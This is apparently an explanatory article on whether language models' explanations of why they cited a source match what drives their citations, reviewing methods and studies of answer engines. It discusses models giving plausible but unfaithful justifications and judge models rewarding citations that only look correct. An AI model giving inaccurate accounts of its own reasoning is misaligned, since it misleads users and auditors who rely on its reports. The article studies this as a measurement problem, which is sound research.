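# Do language models' explanations of why they cite a source match what drives their citations?

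## What is being asked when a model is asked why it cited a source?

An answer engine searches the web and uses a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to generate more of it) to write an answer with links to sources. Examples include ChatGPT's web search, Perplexity and the AI Overviews on Google's results pages. Users can ask these systems why they cited a particular page, and the replies tend to give the reasons a careful researcher would give, such as that the page is accurate, that its author has credentials or that it is recent. A self-explanation is any statement a model makes about why it chose or would choose a source.

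Researchers can check a model's explanations of its citations against evidence of what changes or predicts them, but this is harder than it sounds. The question "Why did you cite this?" assumes that the model chose the source, when in a deployed engine the model makes only part of that choice. The question can also mean several things that are easy to confuse.

### From question to link

When someone asks an answer engine how to fix a lawn full of weeds, to use an example from Google's guide for website owners, the engine must first decide whether to search. In the interfaces (APIs) that AI companies sell to developers, the model usually makes this choice. Google's Gemini models judge from the prompt whether a search would improve the answer. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current information and otherwise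 answers directly, though a developer's instructions can make it more or less likely to search. If the engine doesn't search, the model has no retrieved pages to cite.

If it does search, the model rewrites the question into search queries. For the lawn, Google's examples include "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". These will return different pages, so the model's queries partly determine which sources it can cite, before it has read any page. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*) collected traces of ChatGPT's web search between March and July 2026. With GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, they never saw the engine search for the user's exact words, and for Chinese questions about two thirds of runs searched only in English. Chen and Koudas (2026, *What Drives AI Citations?*) sent 651 questions about US home internet to GPT-5.4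 nano, a small OpenAI model, through OpenAI's API. The model added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand the user had not mentioned to 28%. A preference for recent pages or familiar names can therefore enter at this step. The model at least has access to the queries, since it wrote them.

A search index and a ranking system, which are separate from the model, return a list of results. Google uses the same core ranking systems for its AI features as for ordinary search. In the version Amazon offers developers through AWS, the model receives each result as a title, a web address and a snippet of content. Anthropic also includes the date the page was last updated. These results form the candidate set, the sources from which the model can choose what to cite. These formats don't show why one page ranked above another, or which pages just missed the list.

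Developers can also narrow the set of candidate sources. OpenAI lets them restrict a search to up to 100 websites or block up to 100, and another setting controls how much of the retrieved material reaches the model. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, Claude writes a short program that removes irrelevant results before they enter its input, so it doesn't read the results its own program removed.

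In OpenAI's tool, reasoning models (those that work through intermediate steps before answering) can then open a result and search for text inside it. The model selects which results to open, presumably based on the title and whatever text the search returned. Other models work only from the text the search returns.

OpenAI's *Citation Formatting* recommends that developers give every source an identifier. In this design, the model chooses which source to cite as it writes the answer, and it puts a marker containing that source's identifier at the relevant point. Ordinary software then converts the marker into a link.

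*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that produce the answer and citations in one pass with systems that draft the answer first and add or verify citations afterwards. Of the research methods that draw on outside documents, the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) classifies 58% as retrieving before writing and 18% as looking for evidence once the text exists. Commercial products may divide differently. An earlier Google guide, *AI features and your website*, hints at the second approach, since it described models identifying more supporting pages while a response was being generated. Google's current guide has dropped that description. When a separate step adds the link, the model that wrote the answer is being asked to explain a citation it may not have chosen.

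### Pages read and pages cited

One indication of how much choosing goes on after retrieval is the number of relevant pages that a search engine finds but the answer doesn't cite. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) estimated this number for about 14,000 answers from March and April 2025 by counting the relevant pages in the engine's search log and subtracting those the answer cited. The answers came from LMArena, a site where users compare two models' responses to the same question, and covered 11 search-enabled models from OpenAI, Perplexity and Google.

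Strauss and colleagues' headline figure is that Perplexity's Sonar models visit about ten relevant pages per query and cite three or four. Their table of medians has ten visited and five cited, so it is safer to say that the models cite between a third and a half of the pages they visit. The study treated every page in a log as one the model had consumed and found relevant, assuming that the provider had already filtered out the rest.

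The logs are incomplete. The median answer from OpenAI's GPT-4o models had two pages visited and two cited. Strauss and colleagues think it more likely that OpenAI trimmed the logs to roughly the pages the answer cited than that the models cited every page they visited. As evidence, they note that 7% of the GPT-4o citations pointed to pages missing from the log.

The Sonar figure is also old for this kind of product. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (Zhang, He and Yao, 2026) reports an average of 16.35 citations per prompt for Perplexity across 602 prompts. When Chen and Koudas queried Sonar through its API in the summer of 2026, 96% of its answers had no citations. The two studies used different questions and may have reached Perplexity by different routes, so neither number describes Perplexity in general.

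The finding that models retrieve more pages than they cite has been more consistent than any particular count. Jiang and colleagues found an average of about 23 main candidates and 6.5 cited pages per answer for GPT-5.5 Instant, though the cited count is on the high side because it includes supporting pages that users do not always see. In Chen and Koudas's API tests, GPT-5.4 nano consulted 26 pages for the average question and cited three. All 22,315 links it cited came from its own search results.

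Someone who asks a model why it cited a page is implicitly asking why it chose that page over the twenty or so others. If the model replies that the page was relevant and trustworthy, but most of the uncited pages were too, its reply describes the page without explaining why the model chose it.

### Three questions that sound alike

Suppose the answer in the lawn example links to a page from a lawn-care company. The user asks the model what makes a gardening page worth citing, and it replies that the author should have expertise and nothing to sell. These are its stated criteria, a general account of what makes a source worth citing, independent of any particular choice. The user then asks whether the company's page or one from a university horticulture department is more credible, and the model picks the university's. This is a direct credibility judgement between two named sources. Finally,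 the user asks why the answer cited the company, and the model replies that the page explains the treatment step by step. This is a justification, the reason a model gives for a particular choice.

All three replies could be true, even though they seem to contradict each other. The search may not have returned the university's page, or the page may have explained how to identify the weed but not how to treat it, which would make it more credible but less useful. The stated criteria apply to sources in general, and the credibility judgement ignores whether either page answers the question. Only the justification is about the citation the user can see, and the model chose that citation from a set of candidates the user probably cannot see.

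Evidence about one kind of self-explanation therefore does not automatically apply to the others. A researcher who shows that a model ranks universities above companies has learned something about its credibility judgements, but needs another experiment to find out whether the model cites universities more often when given real pages.

A model's justification may also repeat its instructions. OpenAI suggests optional prompt text to developers that includes directions to rely on "high quality domains" and to draw more than half of citations from widely recognised outlets. A model given that prompt may well mention a source's reputation when asked why it cited the source. It could be repeating the prompt, or its explanation could be correct because the instruction did influence the choice, and readers can't tell which from the wording of the reply.

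The user asks why the model cited a source after the answer is finished, and the model generates its reply as new text from the conversation so far. In Anthropic's API, for instance, a developer's program has to send the earlier search results back so that the system can restore them to Claude's input. The model can then reread the cited page and describe its merits, whether or not those merits influenced the original citation.

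### Drivers, and what makes an explanation faithful

Instead of asking a model why it cited a source, an experimenter can test what drives its choice. A driver is a factor that changes which source the model chooses when an experimenter changes only that factor. In a counterfactual test, the experimenter uses the same question and candidate sources, alters one feature, and sees whether the choice changes.

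Chen and Koudas tested whether the order of sources affects which ones a model cites. They took 100 real questions with eight real sources each, switched web search off, and showed the sources in eight different orders. GPT-5.4 nano cited the same source in 60% of answers when it came first and 43% when it came last. The source's text had not changed, so position is a driver of that model's citations. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite cited a source 57% to 59% of the time regardless of its position. Drivers depend on the model and the task, and both of these were small models choosing from a fixed list.

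Answer engines vary from run to run, which complicates the test. When Chen and Koudas sent the same question to GPT-5.4 nano twice on one day, the pages it cited overlapped by only 15%. A single changed citation after an edit therefore doesn't show that the edit caused the change. To show that, the edit has to change citations more often than repeating the question does.

An experiment of this design also holds retrieval fixed, so it can find only the drivers that act once the candidate set is in place, not those that determine whether a page enters the set, such as how well it matches the rewritten query.

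An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. It is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it names the factors that produced the choice, whether or not it sounds convincing. Suppose the model says it cited the lawn-care page because the author spent 20 years as a groundskeeper. That reason is plausible, and the claim about the author may be true. An experimenter then finds that the model cites the page just as often when the biography is deleted, but stops citing it when the page is moved to the bottom of the list. The explanation was therefore unfaithful, even though nothing in it was false. "I cited it because it was first on the list" would have been faithful but unconvincing.

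Most real cases will be less clear-cut. In the ordering experiment, the last-placed source was still cited 43% of the time, so position was not the only factor. A justification that named a real driver but left out position would be incomplete rather than wrong, so faithfulness is a matter of degree. Whether a justification is faithful is also separate from whether the answer used the source, since a model can attach a citation to a statement it would have made anyway.

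The difference matters to readers deciding when to check a source. A reader who is told that the engine picked a page for its author's expertise has a reason not to look further, but a bad one if expertise had no effect on the choice.

Auditors have a similar problem. An auditor looking for a bias towards well-known brands, for example, could easily read a few thousand justifications and find no mention of brands. That result would be reassuring only if the justifications were faithful. A full record of what each engine retrieved and cited would be better evidence, and Strauss and colleagues want providers to disclose this in a standard form. As long as companies trim their logs, auditors will be tempted to use the model's own account instead.

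Publishers have money at stake when they ask a chatbot how to get cited, but they can't tell from its reply alone whether any of the criteria it states drives citations. Advice about getting cited can look well supported and still fail. Consultants commonly tell publishers to add blocks of frequently asked questions, and when Chen and Koudas compared pages across different websites, those with such blocks had 18.1% more citations. Among pages of the same website, those with the blocks had an estimated 3.4% fewer citations, a difference statistically indistinguishable from zero. The blocks were more common on websites that the engines cited often for other reasons.

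## How can stated reasons be compared with behaviour?

A researcher chooses a set of factors, asks the model to rank or weight them, and measures how much each one changes which source the model picks. A publisher can then check a chatbot's advice about getting cited by comparing the factors' stated order with their measured order. The examples below use accuracy, credentials, recency and relevance to the query.

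*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a formal template. For each factor in a question, it measured how far the model's answers shifted when only that factor changed, and how often the model's explanations implied that the factor had influenced the answer. The more closely the two sets of numbers correlate, the more faithful the explanations. The paper applied this method to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a social-bias test and medical questions. Neither task involved choosing sources, so only the method carries over to citations.

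### Defining the factors

To test whether "credentials" affect a model's choice, an experimenter has to decide which details on the page to vary, and studies have varied different ones. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models choose between news articles, research papers and online sellers. The credentials were follower counts and founding dates for news outlets, and Google Scholar's citation index for journals. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one computer science paper out of ten. It used the prestige of the paper's venue, its authors' citation records and affiliations, and its own citation count. A finding that "credentials matter" could refer to any of these.

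The wording of a credential can also matter. Khan and colleagues found that models often responded differently to an outlet's age depending on whether it was given as a number of years or a founding date. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (2026) sorts 480 publication venues into four prestige tiers and uses the tiers as experimental settings, without claiming that they measure quality. This is a reasonable way to handle credentials in general, because the experimenter only needs to know what changed.

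Recency can be measured in several ways, because a web page can have a publication date, a date of last update and a date for the events it describes. The size of the age gap also matters. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, asked six models to judge which of two answers was better and labelled one as written in 1950 and the other in 2025, but few sets of candidate web pages will contain a gap that large. Relevance depends on the query, so a researcher has to either have people rate how well each page answers the question or plant pages that answer a slightly different one.

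Accuracy is the hardest to measure because the researcher needs to know the right answer, and the answers to many questions people ask a search engine are disputed. Accuracy is also difficult to change alone. A researcher can change a date label and leave the text the same, but making a page inaccurate means rewriting a claim, and the new claim may also be less plausible or disagree with the other candidate sources.

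A model can take an error into account only if it can detect it. If it cites a lawn-care page with the wrong herbicide dose as often as one with the right dose, it may give accuracy little weight, or it may be unable to tell which dose is correct. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher could ask the model in a separate conversation which dose is correct, and then analyse only the cases where it answers correctly.

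Most experiments avoid these difficulties by holding accuracy fixed. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models (models anyone can download) two conflicting facts about a fictional person, place or product. The facts were equally plausible, and each came from an invented newspaper, government agency, person or social media account. Jinadu and colleagues kept every paper's title and abstract the same and changed only the information about its standing. These designs isolate the effect of a source's identity well, but they can't show whether accuracy matters more or less than credentials, because accuracy never varies.

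### Asking for the stated order

A researcher can ask a model to rank the factors, divide 100 points among them, or choose between two at a time. These methods may produce different orders, and so may different wordings of the question. For example, a model might put accuracy first when asked for a "trustworthy" source and relevance first when asked for a "useful" one. It would then have no single stated order to compare with its behaviour.

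A model's stated preferences can change with the wording of the question, so researchers usually ask many times in different words. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, they drew from 20 versions of the question and presented every pair of sources in both orders. Khan and colleagues also compared sources in pairs, and ranked each source by the share of comparisons it won. Both teams asked about particular outlets or kinds of source, but the same approach works for factors, for example by asking whether the model would rather cite a page by an expert or one updated this month. Researchers should report how much the model's stated ranking varies between wordings, because an unstable ranking will sometimes appear to contradict the model's behaviour, whatever that behaviour is.

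Asking these questions in a separate conversation from the choices is safer. A model that has just ranked accuracy first might choose differently because that ranking is still in its context.

### Measuring what changes the choice

A researcher can measure a factor's effect by running a counterfactual test on it and recording the flip rate, the share of choices that change. Alternatively, the researcher can let several features vary at once and use a regression, a statistical method that estimates how much each feature contributes when the others stay the same. Each estimate, called a coefficient, is a behavioural proxy, a measurable stand-in for a driver.

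In a pilot with three small models, Jinadu and colleagues paired one paper's text with the citation counts, venue and author details of each of the ten candidates in turn, then used a regression to estimate which of these details mattered most. In the main experiment, they swapped the details of high- and low-prestige papers and counted how often the choice changed.

Regression has difficulty separating the effects of correlated features. Older papers have had more time to collect citations, so a model that favours highly cited papers will also appear to favour old ones. Jinadu and colleagues included recent papers in every candidate set to reduce this problem, but acknowledge that they couldn't remove it entirely. Survey researchers deal with it by using conjoint experiments, in which respondents choose between profiles, such as those of political candidates, with randomly drawn attributes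 (*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, 2026). If a web page's date and its author's credentials are both drawn at random, neither predicts the other, so the researcher can estimate their effects separately. A drawback is that some of the pages will be unlike anything on the web.

Experiments also need to control for the order of the candidates, because order can itself drive the choice, as Chen and Koudas found for GPT-5.4 nano. Jinadu and colleagues shuffled the papers once for each query and kept that order whenever they changed the details, so order could not cause a systematic difference between conditions. Schuster and colleagues showed every conflict in both orders. This is the stronger control, because a fixed order can make every other factor look weak if a model nearly always picks whatever comes first.

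Finally, the effects of different factors can be compared only if the changes being tested are similar in size. Replacing an off-topic page with one that answers the question is a much larger change than making a page one year newer. Researchers often express effects per standard deviation, a measure of how much a feature typically varies in the data. This puts the factors on a common scale, but makes each effect depend on how much the candidate pages vary in that feature.

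### An invented example with four factors

Suppose a model's explanations list accuracy as the most important factor in choosing sources, followed by credentials, recency and relevance. A researcher measures how many percentage points each factor adds to the chance that the model cites a source, averaged over all the questions in the experiment. She then repeats the experiment with a better test of accuracy. All the figures in this example are invented.

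| Factor | Stated rank | Effect in the first experiment | Effect in the second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | +2 | +20 |
| Credentials | 2 | +8 | +8 |
| Recency | 3 | +6 | +6 |
| Relevance | 4 | +30 | +30 |

Kendall's tau, the statistic Khan and colleagues use to compare rankings, measures how well two orders agree. It looks at every possible pair of factors. A pair is concordant if both orders put the same factor higher and discordant if they don't. When there are no ties,

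tau = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / total pairs.

Tau is 1 when two orders are identical and −1 when they are exactly reversed. Four factors make six pairs. In the first experiment, credentials and recency are the only pair ranked the same way in both orders, so tau is (1 − 5) / 6, or −0.67. The model's stated order looks almost the reverse of the order in its behaviour.

The researcher then notices that nearly all her candidate pages were accurate, and only one set in ten contained both accurate and inaccurate pages. Accuracy can't affect the choice when all the pages in a set are equally accurate, so if it adds 20 points in the mixed sets, it adds only two points on average. Statisticians call this problem restricted range. In the second experiment, every set contains both kinds of page, and accuracy's effect is +20 points. Accuracy now ranks above credentials and recency, as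 it does in the model's stated ranking. Three pairs are concordant and three discordant, so tau is 0.

The two lists now differ only in where they rank relevance. Suppose the +30 came from off-topic pages that the researcher had planted, and the real search engine returned only relevant ones. Relevance then wouldn't distinguish between the candidates the deployed model chooses from, so the researcher can leave it out. The other three factors are in the same order on both lists, so tau is 1.

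The model's behaviour did not change throughout, so the design partly caused the original gap. The right figure depends on the question. A publisher whose pages already reach the candidate set should care most about the last figure, while an engineer working with a poor search engine would want to include relevance. The model may also have ranked relevance last because it assumed that sources would be relevant. The researcher could check this by asking it to rank the other factors for "pages that all answer the question".

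None of these values of tau is strong evidence, because the rankings contain so few factors. Four factors can be ordered in 24 ways, four of which would score −0.67 or lower, so a random order would score that low one time in six. With three factors, a random order would match perfectly one time in six. Rankings of many sources, like those of Khan and colleagues, are less likely to produce such extreme scores by chance.

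Tau also ignores the size of the effects. The two-point difference between credentials and recency could easily be noise, yet it counts as much as the 28-point difference between relevance and accuracy in the first experiment. *From Preference to Reciprocity* (2026), a study of matching between simulated agents, supplements tau with a measure that weights each pair by the size of its gap. In the second experiment, where tau is 0, the gaps within the six pairs add up to 84 points. The discordant pairs account for 56 of those points, so two thirds of the order is reversed by the weighted measure.

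### An invented example with justifications

To test whether a model gave the real reason for a particular choice, which comparing rankings can't show, the researcher changes a feature and checks whether the model's justification mentions it. The acknowledgement rate is the share of justifications that mention the changed feature.

In another invented example, a model makes 100 choices, each between a page labelled with an older date and a page labelled with a newer one. The researcher swaps the labels and asks again, and the model changes its choice in 30 cases. When justifying its choices after the swap, the model mentions the date in 10 of those 30 cases and in 5 of the other 70.

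The acknowledgement rate is therefore 15% overall and 33% among flips. The rate among flips is closer to what the researcher wants to know, because the overall rate includes 70 choices that stayed the same when the dates changed, and many of their justifications may be faithful even if they leave out the date. Marioriyad and colleagues report acknowledgement over all judgements, so their rates correspond to the overall figure.

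The researcher also has to decide what counts as mentioning a factor. A justification that refers to "the 2025 guide" contains a date but doesn't offer it as a reason. Jinadu and colleagues searched the justifications for words related to authority, which is inexpensive and easy to repeat but can't distinguish a reason from a passing reference. Matton and colleagues had a second model judge whether each explanation implied that the factor had influenced the answer.

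Now suppose the researcher runs the same 100 choices again without changing anything, and 12 flip. The date can't be responsible for all 30 of the original flips. It is tempting to subtract and conclude that it was responsible for 18, but this can be badly wrong, as Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) show in *Instability Floors*. They were studying whether language models change their medical decisions when a patient's demographic description changes, and they worked out what flip rate to expect when a decision has two possible outcomes:

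expected flip rate = rerun flip rate + (change in probability)²

The rerun rate here is the average of the rates with the original and the changed labels. The last term is the square of the change in a given choice's probability when the label is changed. The formula applies to each choice separately, but the researcher sees only the total.

Two different models could produce the figures in the example. In the first, the date determines 18 choices and has no effect on the other 82, which produce 12 flips by chance. In the second, the swap raises the probability of choosing a particular page from zero to 60% in 50 of the choices, and the other 50 never change. The second model would also flip 30 choices on average after the swap. On a rerun, it would flip none of the 50 with the original labels and an average of 24 with the swapped ones, and the mean of those two figures is 12. Subtracting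 the rerun flips from the swap flips gives 18 for both models, but the date influenced 18 choices in the first and 50 in the second.

If the eight-point effect of credentials in the earlier example were the same for every question, it would add only about 0.6 points to the flip rate, because the effect is squared. A flip rate no higher than the rerun rate is therefore weak evidence that a factor has no influence.

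Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend checking the direction of the flips. If the flips came only from variation between reruns, about half would go towards the page that had gained the newer date. Suppose 24 of the 30 did. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance less than once in 500 experiments, so the date almost certainly had an effect. This test can still miss a factor that makes the model more likely to cite a page on some questions and less likely on others. The tables in Marioriyad and colleagues' study report the net shift rather than the share of choices that changed. In this example, the net shift would be 18 points (24 minus 6), although 30% of choices changed.

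Models' decisions can change between identical runs often enough to matter in practice. In Bellibatlu and colleagues' tests of six models, the share of decisions that differed between identical runs ranged from 2.5% to 23.7% depending on the model, and for one model from 2.2% to 17.9% depending on the decision. Researchers therefore can't assume that the rate from another study applies to their own.

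Some researchers, including Khan and colleagues and Marioriyad and colleagues, try to avoid disagreements between repeated runs by setting the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are, to zero. This eliminated the disagreements in three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran on their own computer, but not in one they reached through a company's servers. Jinadu and colleagues used the default settings and ran each combination once, so some of their flips would probably have happened without any change to the papers' details.

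A single rerun isn't enough to estimate the noise either. *Exact on Paper* (2026), which tests whether faster ways of running a model change its answers, compares three restarts of the same system. One pair of runs differed on 0.74% of items and another on 1.83%. The paper recommends at least three runs, including some that process the requests in a different order.

A choice also flips more easily when the model was already close to choosing the other option. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven models and found that a user's challenge to an answer had several times more effect when the model was nearly undecided. If a researcher tests dates on evenly matched pages and credentials on pairs with an obvious winner, dates will look more important than they are. Using the same candidate sets for both tests avoids this problem.

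### Two meanings of "rewarded"

Publishers who ask what a model rewards in a source usually mean what gets the source cited. But in AI training, rewards come from comparing answers. Developers collect judgements from people or other models about which of two answers is better, then train the model to produce answers like the preferred ones. A citation is rewarded in this sense if it makes the answer more likely to be preferred.

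A model's preferences about what to cite can differ from those of the people rating its answers. For example, a model could cite recent pages because they tend to come first in its search results, even if the raters don't care about dates. That preference would show up in an experiment on the model's choices but not in a study of the ratings.

In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) studied the second kind of reward by analysing 12,249 comparisons in which researchers chose between two AI-written answers to a scientific question. An answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to be chosen for each standard deviation by which its citations were more diverse than the other answer's, and 3.5 points less likely for each standard deviation by which it had more citations. The age of the cited papers was not significantly associated with the researchers'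 choices, or with those of four open-weight models that judged the same answers. These are correlations, and they concern all the citations in an answer, so they don't show whether researchers would reward a model for choosing one source over another.

In a smaller experiment, Hou and colleagues altered the reference lists of answers and left the text alone. All four judge models became less likely to prefer an answer when its references had the wrong years. Random wrong years from the past reduced this preference more than future years did, which is odd if the models were checking whether the dates made sense. The human raters in the original comparisons could open the cited sources, but the judge models were given only the answers and their references. Feedback from a judge with only that information can reward citations that look right, whether or not the sources are accurate.

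## Which pages do deployed answer engines cite?

One way to find patterns in an engine's citations is to send it thousands of questions, record the links in its answers, and check what the cited pages have in common. Researchers who do this don't change any pages or ask the model to explain its citations. These observational studies have the advantage of testing commercial engines on real web pages. Their main weakness is that the researchers don't control which pages the search returns.

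In one of the largest studies of which pages answer engines cite, *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, Moore and Dunne (2026) collected about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews over six months. Both work for Discovered Labs, a company that tracks AI citations for clients. Its analysts wrote the study's questions for 19 of those clients, all of which sell software to businesses. The company has a commercial interest in finding changes that publishers can make to their pages, although several of its results contradict consultants' common advice.

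### Pages that match the question

Moore and Dunne's main result comes from a small part of their data, 4,015 pages from 297 websites belonging to the clients or their competitors. They measured each page's overlap with the client's full set of questions as the number of words the two shared, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. They compared pages only with others on the same website, so that a famous website's popularity could not produce the result. The coefficient for overlap was +0.37 on a logarithmic scale, so a page with one standard deviation more overlap had roughly 30% more citations.

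The effect was larger on the clients' own pages (+0.77) than on competitors' pages (+0.31). The analysts wrote the questions with those clients in mind, so the questions may have used the clients' vocabulary. The result also didn't help much with prediction. A model that Moore and Dunne fitted to citations from before April 2026 accounted for only 1.8% of the variation between pages in April's citations.

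Chen and Koudas used a similar design on 468,037 citations from ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They tested fourteen page features and trusted only the two that passed all five statistical tests. These measured how close in meaning a page's title and its best-matching paragraph were to one of the questions. Pages had 14.1% more citations for each standard deviation increase in the title's closeness, and 15.5% more for the paragraph's. Word overlap, the measure Moore and Dunne used, passed four tests and was associated with 9.1% more citations. In both studies, pages that matched the question better had more citations, but the effect of overlap was about three times as large in the company's data.

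Neither study found clear evidence that the page features consultants recommend increase citations. In Chen and Koudas's comparison of pages on the same website, pages with summary boxes got 6.9% more citations and pages with structured data (code that describes a page's contents to search engines) got 5.3% fewer, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Moore and Dunne found no clear effect of question-and-answer sections on the clients' and competitors' pages. The text and tables in Moore and Dunne's paper disagree in places, for example on whether longer pages get more citations, but both give the same figure for word overlap.

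These results fit a model's explanation that it cited a page because the page was relevant. They would also fit a model that picked at random from a good search engine's results, because search engines select pages for relevance too. A closer title match came with 16.8% more citations from Gemini but no more from ChatGPT. Chen and Koudas attribute this difference to ChatGPT rewriting questions more heavily before it searches.

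### Recency

Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT and Gemini cite older pages a little less. For each additional standard deviation of age, a page had 4.2% fewer citations from ChatGPT and 5.2% fewer from Gemini, with no clear difference for Perplexity. In Moore and Dunne's data, older pages had more citations before April 2026 but fewer during April. Part of the pattern before April may be an artefact, since a page published in March can't be cited in January.

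Other studies report how old the cited pages are. In Moore and Dunne's data, the median age of a cited page was 5.1 months for Claude and 8.0 for ChatGPT. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, studied 160,860 citations from Doubao, DeepSeek, Tencent Yuanbao and Qwen, using a monitoring tool made by their employer, Aidso. They estimated that the number of cited pages halves with every 39 days of age for questions about current matters, and with every 68 days for questions where timing matters less. But a model that ignores dates will still cite mostly new pages if its search returns mostly new pages, so to show that a model prefers recent pages, a researcher also needs the ages of the pages that the search returned but the model didn't cite.

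Jiang and colleagues had this information for ChatGPT because their traces include the uncited candidates. They ran 80 questions 20 times each on GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. For each feature, they calculated the AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen cited page scores higher than a randomly chosen uncited one. An AUC of 0.5 means the feature is no better than chance at telling the two apart.

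| What distinguishes the candidates | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant |
|---|---|---|
| How often the page turned up in the other runs | 0.619 | 0.651 |
| Length of the text the search returned | 0.612 | 0.625 |
| Position in the search results | 0.561 | 0.623 |
| Recency of publication | 0.482 | 0.535 |

For both models, recency was indistinguishable from chance as a predictor of citation. The other three features helped predict citation, but none was a strong predictor. The cited pages again include supporting pages that users may not see.

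These findings could both be right if recency matters mostly before the model chooses among the candidate pages. In Chen and Koudas's tests, GPT-5.4 nano sometimes added the current year to its queries, and the search system may also favour new pages. "I cited it because it was recent" would then be a poor account of how the model chose among the candidates, but partly true of the whole process, since the model wrote the queries. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and different kinds of question.

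### Credentials

Chen and Koudas recorded whether each page named an author. Across all websites, pages that named one had 14.9% more citations than pages that didn't. Among pages of the same website, they had 4.6% fewer, a difference indistinguishable from zero. The researchers also re-ran the questions through OpenAI's API to see the list of pages that ChatGPT's search returned. Among pages at the same position in that list, those with an author box had slightly lower odds of being cited.

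This is weak evidence against a preference for expertise. A byline doesn't show that the author knows the subject, and neither this study nor Moore and Dunne's measured authors' qualifications. Comparing pages within a website also misses any advantage that all the site's pages share, such as a hospital's name.

Studies of whole websites come closer to measuring reputation. Chen and Koudas used five measures of a website's standing, based on links and traffic, and found that websites scoring one standard deviation higher had 21% to 30% more citations. After they accounted for how many of each website's pages the engines cited at least once, the higher-scoring websites had 5% to 8% fewer citations. Higher-scoring websites therefore seem to do well mainly because the engines cite more of their pages. Individual pages had a smaller advantage, with 6.6% more citations per page for each standard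 deviation in the website's score on one of the link-based measures.

Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, sent 55,936 queries to six AI engines and to Google and Bing in the summer of 2025. Of all the websites that appeared, 37% appeared only in the AI engines' answers and 38% in both kinds of result. The AI engines' sources were no more credible than those of ordinary search, according to Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. Gemini's sources scored lowest, but Wikipedia made up 41% of its rated citations, so Gemini's average depends heavily on Wikipedia's score.

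Zhang and colleagues also conclude that all the AI engines except ChatGPT cite less popular websites than traditional search engines return. The median traffic ranks in their table support this when the comparison is with Google, but when it is with Bing, they support it for only three of the six engines (Copilot, Gemini and Grok).

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on types of source. To build the dataset CITETRACE, Seo and colleagues put 11,200 questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, to ten models from five companies and classified 761,495 citations. Blogs and social media made up 29% of these, companies' pages 21%, official institutions 18% and research 9%. The researchers judged that 27.1% of the citations came from a type of source unsuited to the subject, such as a personal blog cited on a medical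 question.

The models differed widely in the sources they cited. GPT-5 drew 42% of its citations from official institutions and used an unsuitable type of source in 8% of cases. For Claude Haiku, 32% of citations were to blogs and 30% were unsuitable. On a question about vitamin A in fish oil, all ten models reached the same conclusion, but Anthropic's cited the US National Institutes of Health while Perplexity's and Google's cited marketing blogs. An explanation that a model looks for authoritative sources would fit GPT-5's citations much better than those of most other models.

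Even GPT-5's record doesn't show that the model prefers official sources. Seo and colleagues calculate that differences between companies account for 96% of the variation between models in how suitable their sources are, and suggest that the companies' search systems are responsible. That is plausible, but models from the same company also tend to share training methods and data, so the figure doesn't separate the effect of the search system from that of the model.

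### Accuracy

None of these studies compared the accuracy of the pages a model cited with that of the candidates it didn't cite, so they can't show whether the model favours accurate pages. Two of them measured something that is easy to mistake for this comparison.

Over two weeks in February 2026, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues asked six chatbots 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC News stories (*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro included a link in 84.7% of its answers, the lowest share of the six, but ranked third for accuracy, with 93.7% correct. GPT-5 included a link in 97.8% of its answers but ranked fifth, with 85.0% correct. Across the six models, the rank correlation between how often they cited sources and how often they were right was 0.31 (p = 0.54).

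With only six models, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a real relationship. The study also measured how often each model cited anything, after the researchers had told the models to cite their sources. That rate doesn't show how carefully a model chooses which pages to cite.

Suzgun and colleagues had three language models classify 1,497 wrong chatbot answers. In 38.8% of cases the chatbot had found nothing useful, and in 32.7% it had found a page on the same topic with different details. It had found the right page and misread it in only 3.3%. These chatbots' accuracy therefore depends mostly on which pages they find, though the model influences this by helping to word the search queries.

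CITETRACE (Seo et al.) measures whether an answer accurately reports what its source says, and finds that 30.6% of citations distort the page they link to. GPT-5 had the most suitable sources but distorted 42.3% of them, while Claude Haiku distorted 12.3%. GPT-4o mini assigned the labels and agreed well with human annotators. The test doesn't check whether the page itself is true, so an answer that faithfully repeats a false page would pass. None of this evidence tests a model's claim that it cites pages for their accuracy.

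### Why these correlations are weak evidence about the model

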